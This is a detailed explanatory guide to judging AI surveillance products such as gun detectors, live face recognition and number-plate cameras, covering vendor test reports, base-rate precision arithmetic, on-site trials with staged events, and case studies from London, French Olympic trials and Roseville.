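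ZeroEyes has held both the trial-stage and full designations. For the trial stage, ZeroEyes said, DHS considered its testing plans and customers' testimonials. For full designation, the company had to show successful deployments and thorough testing, according to Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*. Dave McWhorter, ZeroEyes' consultant on the application and a former deputy project leader of the SAFETY Act programme, said the designation showed that DHS recognised the product as effective. But DHS tells applicants that neither designation nor certification is an endorsement, and under its rules a designation doesn't establish that a product meets any customer's purchasing requirements.

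### Six checks on a test report

A buyer can save time by making these checks in order, because a report on the wrong version of the software is of little use even if the laboratory was independent.

1. **Is it the same version?** Idemia says it cut its errors in NIST's visa test by more than 40% between its 2025 and 2026 submissions. An agency still running the older algorithm could therefore expect at least two-thirds more errors on the same images than the new result suggests. This happens in practice: Britain's national police database still used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software in 2025. NIST's *nec+0002 FRIFTE E1N Report Card* (2026), for a fingerprint algorithm, shows how to prevent confusion. It lists a checksum for each software file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. A buyer can ask the vendor to match such a code to the product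 on offer.

2. **Is it the same threshold?** The one-in-a-million false match rate in NIST's one-to-one test sounds strict. But the Metropolitan Police compared each of about 18,285 faces in Ilford with a watchlist of 16,843, which amounts to some 308 million comparisons. At one false match per million, the force would have had about 300 false alerts in six hours. It had none, so its system must have been working at a much stricter setting than that. A stricter setting also misses more people, so the miss rate from the one-to-one test would not apply.

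3. **Are the images similar?** A review of test footage for the European Commission by Marcenaro (2016) concluded that some sequences suit only particular functions and that not every dataset fits every real environment. A shop with cameras above the door should look past a vendor's mugshot results to any for webcam pictures or for faces turned well away from the camera. A school should check how large the gun appeared in the test footage and how bright the scene was.

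4. **Had the developer seen the test data?** Software can learn the peculiarities of a test set and then do worse on anything else. Howell reported that i-LIDS would have a public training set, a public testing set and a private evaluation set, and only results on the private one would be safe from this problem. LFW, the likely source of Facewatch's 99.87%, is a public collection that developers have had for years.

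5. **Is the report complete?** It should give the number of events, both kinds of error, any exclusions and the results in every category, including those in which the product did badly. *ZeroEyes marks successful 2025 highlighted by rapid growth* (2026) announces more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023. That shows the service can detect real guns, but without the number of misses nobody can turn it into a detection rate.

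6. **Who paid, and who could have stopped publication?** A vendor's money doesn't make a result false. Edgeworth's audit of ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking commissioned, disclosed enough of its method for outsiders to find the main weakness. The greater danger is that a vendor pays for several tests and publishes the best. The buyer should ask the laboratory, as well as the vendor, whether it ran others.

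A vendor may have good reasons for failing one of these checks. For example, a small company with a new gun detector cannot produce a NIST ranking and may have to pay for its own test. The buyer can still ask to read the full report and speak to the testers.

### Do laboratory scores matter on the street?

Sceptics argue that accuracy on tidy photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on a crowded pavement, and the gap between published figures is large. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of true matches in NIST's 2024 test. Corsight's software, at a threshold of 55, missed 10.7% of the times the volunteers walked past police cameras. These are different algorithms at different settings, so the comparison cannot show how much accuracy any one product loses outdoors. But people on a street look down at their phones and walk behind one another, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

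Site conditions can change how well the same product performs, as with ShotSpotter's shortfall in Manhattan. The police could not have predicted which borough would have problems from a laboratory score for the software.

Defenders of laboratory tests reply that the tests screen out weak products cheaply and let buyers compare the rest on equal terms. The screening argument holds for poor scores. An algorithm that often fails on sharp, well-lit photographs is unlikely to do better in the rain, so a poor score is a good reason to reject a product, but a high score is only a reason to keep it on the shortlist. Public results also let outsiders check a vendor's claims, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its case against the face recognition company IntelliVision.

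Comparing algorithms is less useful near the top of the table, where they may differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Moving a camera from the ceiling to face height could easily affect accuracy more than choosing the first-ranked algorithm over the tenth.

Screening also depends on vendors submitting their systems for testing. The British government stopped offering evaluations for the hardest i-LIDS scenario, following a person across several cameras, because too few developers took part. In face recognition, a buyer can reasonably ask why a company has no NIST result, since entry is free and NIST has tested hundreds of algorithms. A school choosing between Omnilert and ZeroEyes can't ask the same question, because no comparable test exists for their products. It will have to rely much more on a trial with its own cameras.

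## Working out how many alerts will be false

Before arranging a trial, a school can estimate what share of a system's alerts will be correct. The estimate requires a detection rate, a false alert rate and a base rate. The vendor should supply the first two, but the base rate depends on the school.

### The formula

Call the detection rate S, the false alert rate per item examined F, and the base rate p. Suppose a face recognition system scans N people. Of these, pN are on the watchlist, and the system raises correct alerts for pSN of them. The other (1 − p)N people are not on the list, and they cause (1 − p)FN false alerts. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so N cancels out:

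> precision = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

In a crowd of 100,000 that includes ten people on the watchlist, a system with a detection rate of 90% and a false alert rate of 0.1% would find nine of the ten and raise about 100 false alerts. Its precision would be 9 in 109, or about 8%, so officers who stopped everyone it flagged would have the wrong person about eleven times out of twelve. The vendor could still truthfully say that its software correctly ignores about 99.9% of people who aren't on the watchlist.

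Cutting the false alert rate to 0.01% leaves about ten false alerts and raises precision to 47%. If the system instead found all ten people but kept the 0.1% rate, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. About half the alerts are false when the false alert rate equals the base rate times the detection rate (F = p × S), so the false alert rate has to be well below the base rate for the system to be useful.

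A false alert rate of 0.1% is a realistic starting figure. British officials set it as the target for a face recognition trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The system raised no false alerts in about 7,500 faces, while the target would have allowed seven or eight.

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to alarms that warn of break-ins to computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the target is. The paper's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

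Axelsson then imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, software that detected every trace could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. But if the software raised 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of its alarms would be real.

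Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep responding to an alarm that was usually false. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on computer security, and a school secretary watching for guns may behave differently from an engineer in a paper mill. The 50% figure is therefore better read as a warning that false alarms reduce trust than as a precise threshold.

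### A district with 9,500 cameras

Gun-detection vendors who publish a false alert rate tend to give it per camera per day. That rate can't be put directly into the formula, so counting a year's alerts is easier.

Suppose a school district has 9,500 cameras, and each raises one false alert every 1,000 days, or almost three years. The district then gets 9.5 false alerts a day, or about 3,470 a year. If a gun is visible to the cameras five times a year and the software detects 90% of these events, the district also gets 4.5 correct alerts a year. About one in 770 alerts, or 0.13%, is then correct.

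For half the alerts to be correct, each camera would have to run for more than 2,000 years between false alerts. Scylla advertises a rate of 0.1 false alerts per camera per day for its gun detector, which is a hundred times the rate assumed here. At that rate, this district would get 950 false alerts a day, and only one in about 77,000 alerts would be for a real gun.

Human reviewers can greatly improve these figures. If they reject 99% of the false alerts and pass on 95% of the real ones, the schools receive about 35 false alerts a year and four real ones, a precision of 11%. If they reject 99.9% of the false alerts, precision rises to about 55%, so nearly half of the alerts the schools receive are still false.

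### One false match in half a million faces

British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, began a trial of live face recognition at London stations on 11 February 2026. According to *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, the force had run 18 deployments by the end of July. These cost about £321,000 and took nearly 100 hours of officers' time. The system raised one alert, for the wrong person. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the system scanned more than 500,000 faces and that no arrests resulted directly from it.

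A spokesperson for the force said officers had found people sought by the courts and made "associated arrests" for offences such as assault and theft, but that these did not result directly from an alert. The arrests are therefore not evidence that the software works, though they may be a good argument for putting officers in stations.

Before the trial, British Transport Police's answers to frequently asked questions cited the Metropolitan Police's experience that about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" is incorrect. The figure makes sense only per face scanned, although most readers would take a recognition to be a match. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so about one match in 208 was wrong. At one error per 230,000 faces, half a million faces should produce about two false alerts,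 and the stations produced one. The accuracy claim therefore held up, even though the trial found nobody.

In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the false alert rate had little to do with it. The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street structures there between October 2025 and March 2026. The figures for arrests and operations in the table come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and the number of faces comes from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

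| | Croydon | Railway stations |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 24 | 18 |
| Faces scanned | More than 470,000 | More than 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests from alerts | 173 | 0 |

If each arrest in Croydon followed a separate correct alert, precision there was at least 99.4%. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* cautions that nobody outside the force can confirm the single false alert, because the police have not released the full evaluation. The Metropolitan Police's published deployment log for January to March 2026 is consistent with that count, showing one false alert at the Croydon site, on 9 January.

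The stations had a very low false alert rate but no useful alerts because correct alerts come only from the few people on the watchlist, while false alerts come from the hundreds of thousands who are not on it. The Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 figures give roughly one correct alert per 1,500 faces and one false alert per 300,000. If correct alerts fell to one per million faces and the false alert rate stayed the same, there would be about three false alerts for each correct one, and precision would drop from 99.5% to about 25%.

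The watchlist is the most likely reason the stations produced so few correct alerts. British Transport Police limited its watchlist to people of interest to the force, and used only custody photographs it already held. According to Transport for London (2026), the trial targeted "high harm" offenders, such as people wanted for sexual offences, robbery and knife crime. The Metropolitan Police search for about 18,000 people at a time. They used the same threshold of 0.64 in three crime-hotspot deployments at or near King's Cross, Waterloo and London Bridge stations between April and July 2026. They scanned about 74,000 faces and got 19 correct alerts and one false one. At that rate, half a million faces would have produced about 130 correct alerts.

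Poor detection could also have contributed. The railway force used cameras on station concourses, where the light and angles may have been worse than on the street. Only a test with volunteers on the watchlist could show whether detection was poor.

### How much one false alert proves

A single false alert in 500,000 faces gives a rate of 0.0002%, but the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. If false alerts occur independently and at a steady rate, the interval runs from about one false alert in 20 million faces to one in 90,000.

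Even this range may be too narrow, because commuters use the same station every day. A man who looks like someone on the watchlist could set off an alert each morning, so false alerts may come in clusters.

The trial shows even less about precision. Its only alert was false, which is compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from 0% to 97.5%. The trial is much better evidence about the rate of correct alerts per face, because it scanned half a million faces without producing one. When something never happens in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The stations' true rate of correct alerts was therefore probably below one in 167,000 faces. That is less than a hundredth of the Metropolitan Police's rate, a gap too large to be bad luck.

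The same rule can be used to check claims of perfection. The 61 correct alerts behind Sussex Police's "100 percent" claim are compatible with up to about 5% of alerts being wrong. The Holyhead trial's lack of false alerts over 7,500 faces is compatible with a false alert rate of up to 0.04%. A rate of 0.04% would be better than the trial's target but more than a hundred times the Metropolitan Police's rate.

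In August, British Transport Police extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, starting at Victoria (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). Scanning more faces will narrow the interval around the false alert rate, but it won't produce many more correct alerts unless more of the people passing through are on the watchlist or the cameras recognise more of those who are.

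### When many false alerts are worth it

Low precision alone doesn't show that a system is a bad purchase. Vendors can reasonably argue that if an alert takes a few seconds to check and a missed gun could get people killed, a school should be willing to check hundreds of harmless alerts for each real one.

The reply can be tested by comparing expected costs. Let B be the benefit of responding to a correct alert and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile on average when

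> precision × B > (1 − precision) × C

B must be more than C times the number of false alerts per correct alert, which is about 11 in the crowd of 100,000 and about 770 in the school district.

In the district, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each alert needs about five minutes a day. If each check costs a dollar of staff time, a correct alert has to be worth more than $770 to justify the checks, and early warning of a gunman is surely worth far more than that. If the school skips the check and every alert brings armed police at a cost of $2,000, a correct alert has to be worth more than $1.5 million. That figure excludes the risk to a pupil whose crisp packet has been mistaken for a gun.

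The benefit also depends on whether the alert changes what happens. The student at Antioch High School fired all his shots within 17 seconds, so even an immediate alert might have come too late to save anyone. If only one correct alert in 20 prevents the harm, the harm has to be 20 times as large to justify the same response. That raises the threshold to about $15,000 for one-dollar checks, which is still easy to meet, and to about $31 million for automatic police responses.

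The system is expensive even though checking its alerts is cheap. At the $385 to $500 a year per camera stream that Igbonoba reported, 9,500 cameras would cost between $3.7 million and $4.8 million a year, though a district that size could probably negotiate a discount. With 4.5 correct alerts a year, the district would pay roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million per correct alert. A district deciding whether to buy should ask what else that money could do for its pupils' safety, and the cost of checking alerts hardly affects the answer.

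The comparison also assumes that reviewers give the thousandth false alert the same attention as the first, which they won't if Axelsson is right about operators. A reviewer who has dismissed 769 umbrellas and phones may dismiss the gun too, and the false alerts will then have lowered the detection rate that was supposed to justify them. Axelsson mentions advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, because the staff are then used to false alarms.

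*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on computer security, argues that responding fully to every alert is costly when real attackers are rare, and that ignoring every alert makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. Similarly, a shop guard can watch a suspected thief for another minute before acting. Waiting is much harder to recommend when the alert is for a gun, so the quick human check matters more there.

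The benefits of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition easily outweigh the harm if the only harm counted is stopping the wrong person. Its 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests. Officers didn't stop four of the ten people it wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer*. Opponents object mainly to scanning three million people who had done nothing to attract suspicion, a harm that doesn't depend on the system's precision.

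A vendor may reasonably argue that false alerts are acceptable in gun detection, but this defence works only if somebody checks each alert before anyone acts on it. It therefore can't support a claim that the alerts are highly trustworthy. A vendor may reasonably claim instead that every alert is a real threat, but defending false alerts is a reason to doubt that claim.

### Why precision doesn't transfer between sites

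Vendors often quote the precision an existing customer achieved. A new customer shouldn't expect the same figure, even with identical software, because the base rate will be different.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows how quickly the rate of correct alerts can change within one city. On 5 January 2026, the force scanned 7,397 faces in the city centre and got eight correct alerts, or one for every 925 faces. Nine days later, with a watchlist of almost the same size, it scanned 12,113 faces at the airport and got two correct alerts, or one for every 6,057. The next day, it got no alerts at the airport.

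Neither place had a false alert on those days. But if the force had used a weaker product with a false alert rate of 0.01%, then at the rates of correct alerts on 5 and 14 January, its precision would have been about 92% in the city centre and 62% at the airport, and a vendor would naturally quote the higher figure.

The next table applies the formula with a detection rate of 90% throughout.

| Base rate | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% | F = 0.001% |
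|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

The same figures repeat along the diagonals because precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the base rate to the false alert rate. If the target is ten times rarer at the new site, the false alert rate must also be ten times lower to keep the same precision.

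The false alert rate is unlikely to stay the same either. A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more people to be mistaken for, and a school with a drama department has more prop guns that can trigger false alerts. Precision is also erratic over short periods. In Cricklewood, north London, on 3 August 2026, the Metropolitan Police had five correct alerts and one false alert among 3,500 faces. That one false alert put precision at 83% and the false alert rate at about 90 times the force's average for 2024–25.

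A buyer should therefore ask for the counts behind a vendor's precision figure: how many targets the system detected and missed, how many false alerts it raised, and how many faces or camera-days those counts cover. The buyer can then redo the calculation using its own base rate. Its incident log is a reasonable starting point for estimating that rate, though the log will usually contain very few gun incidents. If the district with 9,500 cameras expected a visible gun once in ten years instead of five times a year, only about one alert in 38,500 would be real.

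## Testing the system on the buyer's own cameras

A school district that estimates the precision it will get from a vendor's detection rate and false alert rate assumes that the system will work as well on the district's cameras as it did in the vendor's tests. The district can check this with a trial before committing to the product.

The trial measures misses with staged events, such as an actor walking through the lobby with a replica gun, and false alerts with weeks of ordinary footage. The vendor should finish adjusting the software before the trial begins. After that, the version, threshold and pass mark stay fixed, because a vendor that can change the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that passes.

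### Choosing the cameras

When a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in January 2025, Omnilert's software was running on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of them was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room, according to the company's statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the school district also blamed the shooter's position relative to the cameras. A student wounded in the shooting is suing Omnilert, which says that its software did not malfunction and that the district decided where to install it.

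A careless site test could have passed the system in that cafeteria. If an actor had held up a replica in front of the one camera running the software, the software would probably have raised an alert, since it did so when police officers drew their guns after the shooting. Omnilert cites the alerts on police weapons from several cameras as proof that the system was fully functional. Those alerts are good evidence that the software could recognise a gun in that building, but they don't provide a detection rate, because Omnilert's statement gives no count of the police guns that the cameras filmed and the software missed.

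A school therefore needs two detection rates, one for events in view of a camera that runs the software and one for events anywhere in the building. To measure the second, testers can draw random routes on the floor plan, without looking at where the cameras are, and have an actor walk each one with a replica gun in hand. If the cameras film the gun on 40% of the routes and the software detects 95% of the guns they film, it detects a gun on 38% of the routes. The vendor is responsible for the software's 95% detection rate, while the school is responsible for the 40% coverage because it chose the cameras.

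France's national railway, SNCF, had a similar problem when the country tried out video analytics around the 2024 Olympics. SNCF had set up software to detect dangerous crowding, and later checked how it had handled difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July. None of the cameras set up for this purpose could have detected crowding from where they were, according to the independent Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025).

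Later gun detections in Nashville are easy to credit to the wrong product. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* reports that the district installed "a similar system", which had detected at least six guns by March 2026, and treats this as evidence that the technology works when the positioning is good. But Hoodline's *Weapon Scanner Nabs Nashville Dad With Gun at Glencliff School* (2026) attributes the six guns to Evolv's walk-through scanners, which don't use the school's cameras. The district has also put Omnilert on more cameras, but those six detections aren't evidence of how well Omnilert works.

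They don't give a detection rate for Evolv either. In November 2026 an administrator at another Nashville school found a loaded pistol in a student's backpack, which prompted new questions about the scanners, according to The Nashville Focal's *Whites Creek High School Senior Arrested After Loaded Handgun Found in Backpack* (2026).

A large district can't stage events in front of 9,500 cameras, but it can group them by type of view, such as entrances, corridors, canteens and car parks, and test a random sample from each group. The vendor may object to a camera before the test, for instance because it is too high, but the buyer should then count that camera's area as uncovered.

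### Staging the events

Distance, light, camera angle and crowding all change how much of a gun the camera records. Three distances, two light levels, three angles and two levels of crowding make 36 combinations, so testing eight events in each requires 288 events. The testers should decide the mix of conditions beforehand, because the average detection rate depends on it. Software that detects 98% of guns close to the camera and 60% of distant ones will score 94% if nine events in ten are close, but 79% if only half are.

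Actors should hold the replica weapon in ways that an attacker might. At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, part of the French trial, software from Videtics missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, especially those close to the body. An actor who always points the replica at arm's length would not expose that weakness.

For safety, the testers should work when the school is empty, tell the police beforehand and turn off alerts to anyone who might respond. Adult volunteers can stand in for the crowd. The Comité d'évaluation reports that police officers showed weapons to the cameras outside opening hours during a trial at Willesden Green station on the London Underground in 2022 and 2023. The footage was meant to help train the software to recognise weapons, so it could not also have provided a fair test.

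### How many events are enough

If a system detects a share d of all events, its chance of detecting n events in a row is d to the power n, provided the events are independent. To support a claim of 99% at 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a system with a lower detection rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

> 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

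To show a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, the buyer needs 299 test events without a miss, or more if the system misses any. A score of 20 out of 20 supports a detection rate of only about 86%, because a system that misses one gun in seven would still detect all 20 about one time in twenty.

| Detection rate to support | Events needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
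| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good system can easily fail the shortest test, which requires it to detect 59 events without a miss. If a vendor claims 95% and its system actually detects 98%, the system has only a 30% chance of passing. A test of 208 events that allows five misses is just as strict with a system that falls short of 95%, but the 98% system passes it 76% of the time. At five minutes an event, the longer test takes about 17 hours, or two to three working days.

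A pass mark of 95 detections in 100 events is too low to verify a 95% claim, because that result only supports a detection rate of at least about 90%. Results for a single condition are weaker evidence because they rest on fewer events. For example, eight detections out of eight in dim light at long range support a rate of at least about 69%. A test that small can reveal a serious weakness but can't rule out a moderate one. Comparing error rates between groups of people requires even larger samples.

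All these figures assume independent events, but repeated tests with one actor on one camera are far from independent. If the software recognises a black replica on a camera in a bright lobby, it will probably recognise it the next 29 times too. Those repeats are very weak evidence of how it will perform on the camera that faces a sunny window.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of events by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of events per camera and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how alike the results from one camera are. Suppose a school stages 300 events, 30 on each of ten cameras, and the system detects them all. If ρ is 0.2, they count as about 44 independent events and support a detection rate of 93%. If ρ is 1, they count as ten and support 74%. If the school instead stages three events on each of 100 cameras and ρ is 0.2, the 300 events count as about 214 and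 support 98.6%.

The buyer can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, so they have to assume a value. Using more cameras makes the assumption matter less. The same reasoning applies to actors, clothing and replicas.

### Running silently on ordinary footage

During the second part of the trial, the software records its alerts but doesn't send them to anyone, so a false alert can't bring armed police to a school and staff don't change their behaviour in response to alerts.

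The 3/n rule for events that never occur during a test also works for false alerts counted over camera-days. If a system averages r false alerts per camera-day, the chance of seeing none in T camera-days is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on r is about 3/T. To support a claim of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 camera-days, the buyer needs about 3,000 camera-days with no false alerts, such as 100 cameras for 30 days or 40 cameras for 75 days. A single false alert raises the requirement to about 4,700 camera-days.

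A weaker claim needs much less footage. Thirty camera-days without a false alert would support Scylla's advertised rate of 0.1 per camera per day. A buyer with 30 cameras could collect that footage in one day, but it would cover only that day's weather. In France, the operators adjusted their software in fine weather before the Olympics, but had to switch off some cameras when heavy rain came. A camera that is off raises no false alerts but also detects nothing, so the buyer should report those hours as failures.

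Many false alerts can have the same cause. SNCF counted 168 false alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, and in 94 of them the software mistook station furniture for luggage. If a bench triggers an alert every morning, those alerts come from one fault, which the vendor may be able to fix in minutes by redrawing the detection zone. The buyer should list false alerts by camera and cause, and restart the count on any camera the vendor adjusts.

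Cannes had only four days to set up the software for its film festival and did not test it for long enough. Over the 13-day festival, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alerts. That is about 168 per camera per day, or one every 30 seconds for the single officer on duty. Officers processed 25,639 of the alerts, and none required sending anyone to intervene. Running the software for even one busy day without sending its alerts to officers would have exposed the problem.

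### Deciding what really happened

A reviewer then has to decide which alerts were correct, preferably without knowing what the software concluded. A reviewer who sees a red box around a man's hand with the word "gun" beside it is more likely to mistake an unclear image of a phone for a gun. The buyer can remove these markings and mix the alert clips with random clips that raised no alert, so that reviewers can't tell which clips the software flagged. For staged events, reviewers can judge most alerts by checking them against a log of when each event happened, kept on a clock synchronised with the cameras.

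The definition of a correct alert needs as much care as the labelling. The French operators kept getting alerts that were technically correct but useless, such as those for maintenance workers in a tunnel closed to the public, where the software was set to detect people. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, recorded 1,222 true and 324 false intrusion alerts during the Olympics, a precision of 79%. It classed only 11 of the 1,546 alerts, or 0.7%, as operationally relevant. The test should report both percentages, because a vendor could quote just the first and a critic just the second.

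The Olympics exaggerate that difference, because stations were full of staff who could deal with problems before the control room needed to. But SNCF found something similar with abandoned objects. Of its 270 alerts, 102 were technically correct, and 81 of those were for cleaning equipment.

Before the test starts, the buyer should write down the pass mark, the definition of a correct alert and the rule for a second attempt. A contract can tie payment to the result only if both sides know in advance what counts as a pass. A product with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A vendor that fails should therefore be retested on new events and against a stricter standard, and the report should still include the original result.

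### Products that take written instructions

In products that let a guard type in what to look for, each instruction works as a separate detector, with its own misses and false alerts. A system that does well on "person holding a gun" may do worse even on "someone with a firearm", so the buyer has to test the exact wording guards will use.

If the buyer records the staged events, it can replay them for every wording instead of staging them again. But if it tries 20 wordings for the same target and keeps the best, it may have picked the one that happens to suit those clips, so it needs a second set of recordings to measure how well that wording performs. Testing many instructions also means that some can pass by chance. If 20 different instructions all fall just short of the required detection rate, on average one of them will still pass a test at 95% confidence.

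A guard can quickly estimate how many false alerts a new instruction will cause by running it over last month's ordinary footage before using it live. This test won't show how often the instruction misses a rare target. A sensible compromise is to let guards choose freely from a list of tested instructions and have the system mark any other instruction as untested.

NVIDIA promotes an arrangement in which a vision-language model checks a detector's alerts. The model can only remove alerts, so if the detector finds 95% of the guns and the model confirms 95% of those, the pair finds about 90%. The buyer should keep the preliminary alerts as well as the final ones, to see which stage missed a gun.

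### What the French trial found

The French trial was one of the largest public tests of video analytics on working cameras, covering about 800 cameras at some 70 places. France's national testing laboratory had first tested five products on prepared footage. Users in the Paris region then used software from Wintics, while Cannes used software from Videtics. The Comité d'évaluation found that results on real cameras generally differed from those in the laboratory.

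The table shows how much the results varied by type of event. The operators used different cameras, thresholds and definitions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
| Person in a forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 893 | 26% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
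| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 67% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% |

The committee judged detection of intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density broadly satisfactory, but detection of fires and fallen people very unsatisfactory. The software mistook flashing police lights and illuminated signs for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person lying on the ground. The Paris police abandoned fall detection during the set-up phase, so their published counts contain no false alerts for falls.

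Abandoned luggage is difficult to detect because the software has to identify the bag's owner. The software raised false alerts when the owner was sitting down or wore clothes the colour of the wall. It could also miss an abandoned bag when a stranger was standing next to it.

Only Cannes tried gun detection. Wintics had decided not to offer it because it didn't consider its software good enough. At the film festival, Videtics' software raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. By the Christmas market it was detecting the weapons of soldiers on patrol, which the committee attributes to lower cameras, better settings and closer work with the vendor. It still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns, and the only alert that officers went to check was for a blunt katana won at the funfair.

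Cannes had also raised the alert threshold after the festival, which probably caused more misses. Detecting the soldiers' weapons is an improvement, but nobody counted how many weapons passed the cameras, so the detection rate at the market is unknown.

Throughout the trial, operators rarely looked for events that the software had missed. The committee had repeatedly asked for checks on a sample and wanted staff to stage intrusions, small fires and abandoned bags. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols that had entered a forbidden area. The police checked whether it had missed any others only after the committee asked them to. They found none, but detecting two out of two is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 22%.

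Some settings made misses almost certain. RATP set the software to report crowd movements only above a high speed, and got no such alerts during the Olympics. This meant there were no false alerts of this type, but it provided no evidence that the software can detect a stampede.

France's upper house, the Sénat, concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed moving the end of the trial from 2027 to 2030. A few weeks of staged events could show how much the software misses, which counting alerts for more years won't do.

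### Checking for misses after installation

Performance can change after a system passes its test, for example when somebody knocks a camera, a shop puts up a bright sign, or the vendor sends an update. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, the software counted runners as going the wrong way because its direction setting was reversed, and the vendor could not correct it before the race ended.

For fairly common events, the buyer can estimate misses by watching footage that raised no alert. Suppose 40 cameras watch fenced yards for 30 days and raise 200 correct intrusion alerts. The remaining footage makes about 172,600 ten-minute clips. A reviewer watches 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds two intrusions. That suggests about 345 misses and a detection rate of 37%. With only two misses in the sample, however, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 14% to 83%.

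Sampling only the clips in which something moves gives a more precise estimate for the same effort. If 8,600 clips contain movement and include all the missed intrusions, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 40 missed intrusions, which narrows the interval to between 30% and 45%. This works as long as the motion detector doesn't miss the same people as the intrusion detector.

Guns appear too rarely for random sampling to work. A school could instead stage ten events a month, or 120 a year, across different seasons and cameras. It should also check the footage whenever staff or police report a gun that the system didn't. SNCF checked its incident reports this way and found none that matched the events and cameras in the trial. This is mildly reassuring, but the reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed.

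After a software update, the buyer can replay the recorded staged events through the new version. The overall detection rate may not reveal important changes. If the new version detects four guns that the old one missed but misses five that the old one detected, the rate barely changes, but all five new misses could be at the main entrance. Replaying old footage doesn't test the cameras, so the buyer still needs to stage some live events. The vendor should never receive the recordings, because it could train the software on them.

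Publishing the counts lets outsiders find mistakes. SNCF said more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Subtracting the other types of alert leaves at least 684 correct intrusion alerts. But SNCF counted only 660 across all six events in its trial, which should include the Olympics, so at least one of the figures appears to be wrong.

### What Roseville learned from its alerts

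Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and vehicles linked to felonies, raised in 2023 and 2024 by number-plate cameras made by Flock. The department says 1,011, or 71%, were misreads and 416 were correct matches. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports that Business Insider obtained the internal records.

The 71% therefore measures reading errors, not outdated lists. In one case, the cameras read a 9 as an 8 and flagged the same innocent driver's car as stolen at least six times, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). Police supervisors also complained in emails about vehicles the cameras missed. The 71% can't include these misses, because a missed vehicle raises no alert, and the police have not published a count of them.

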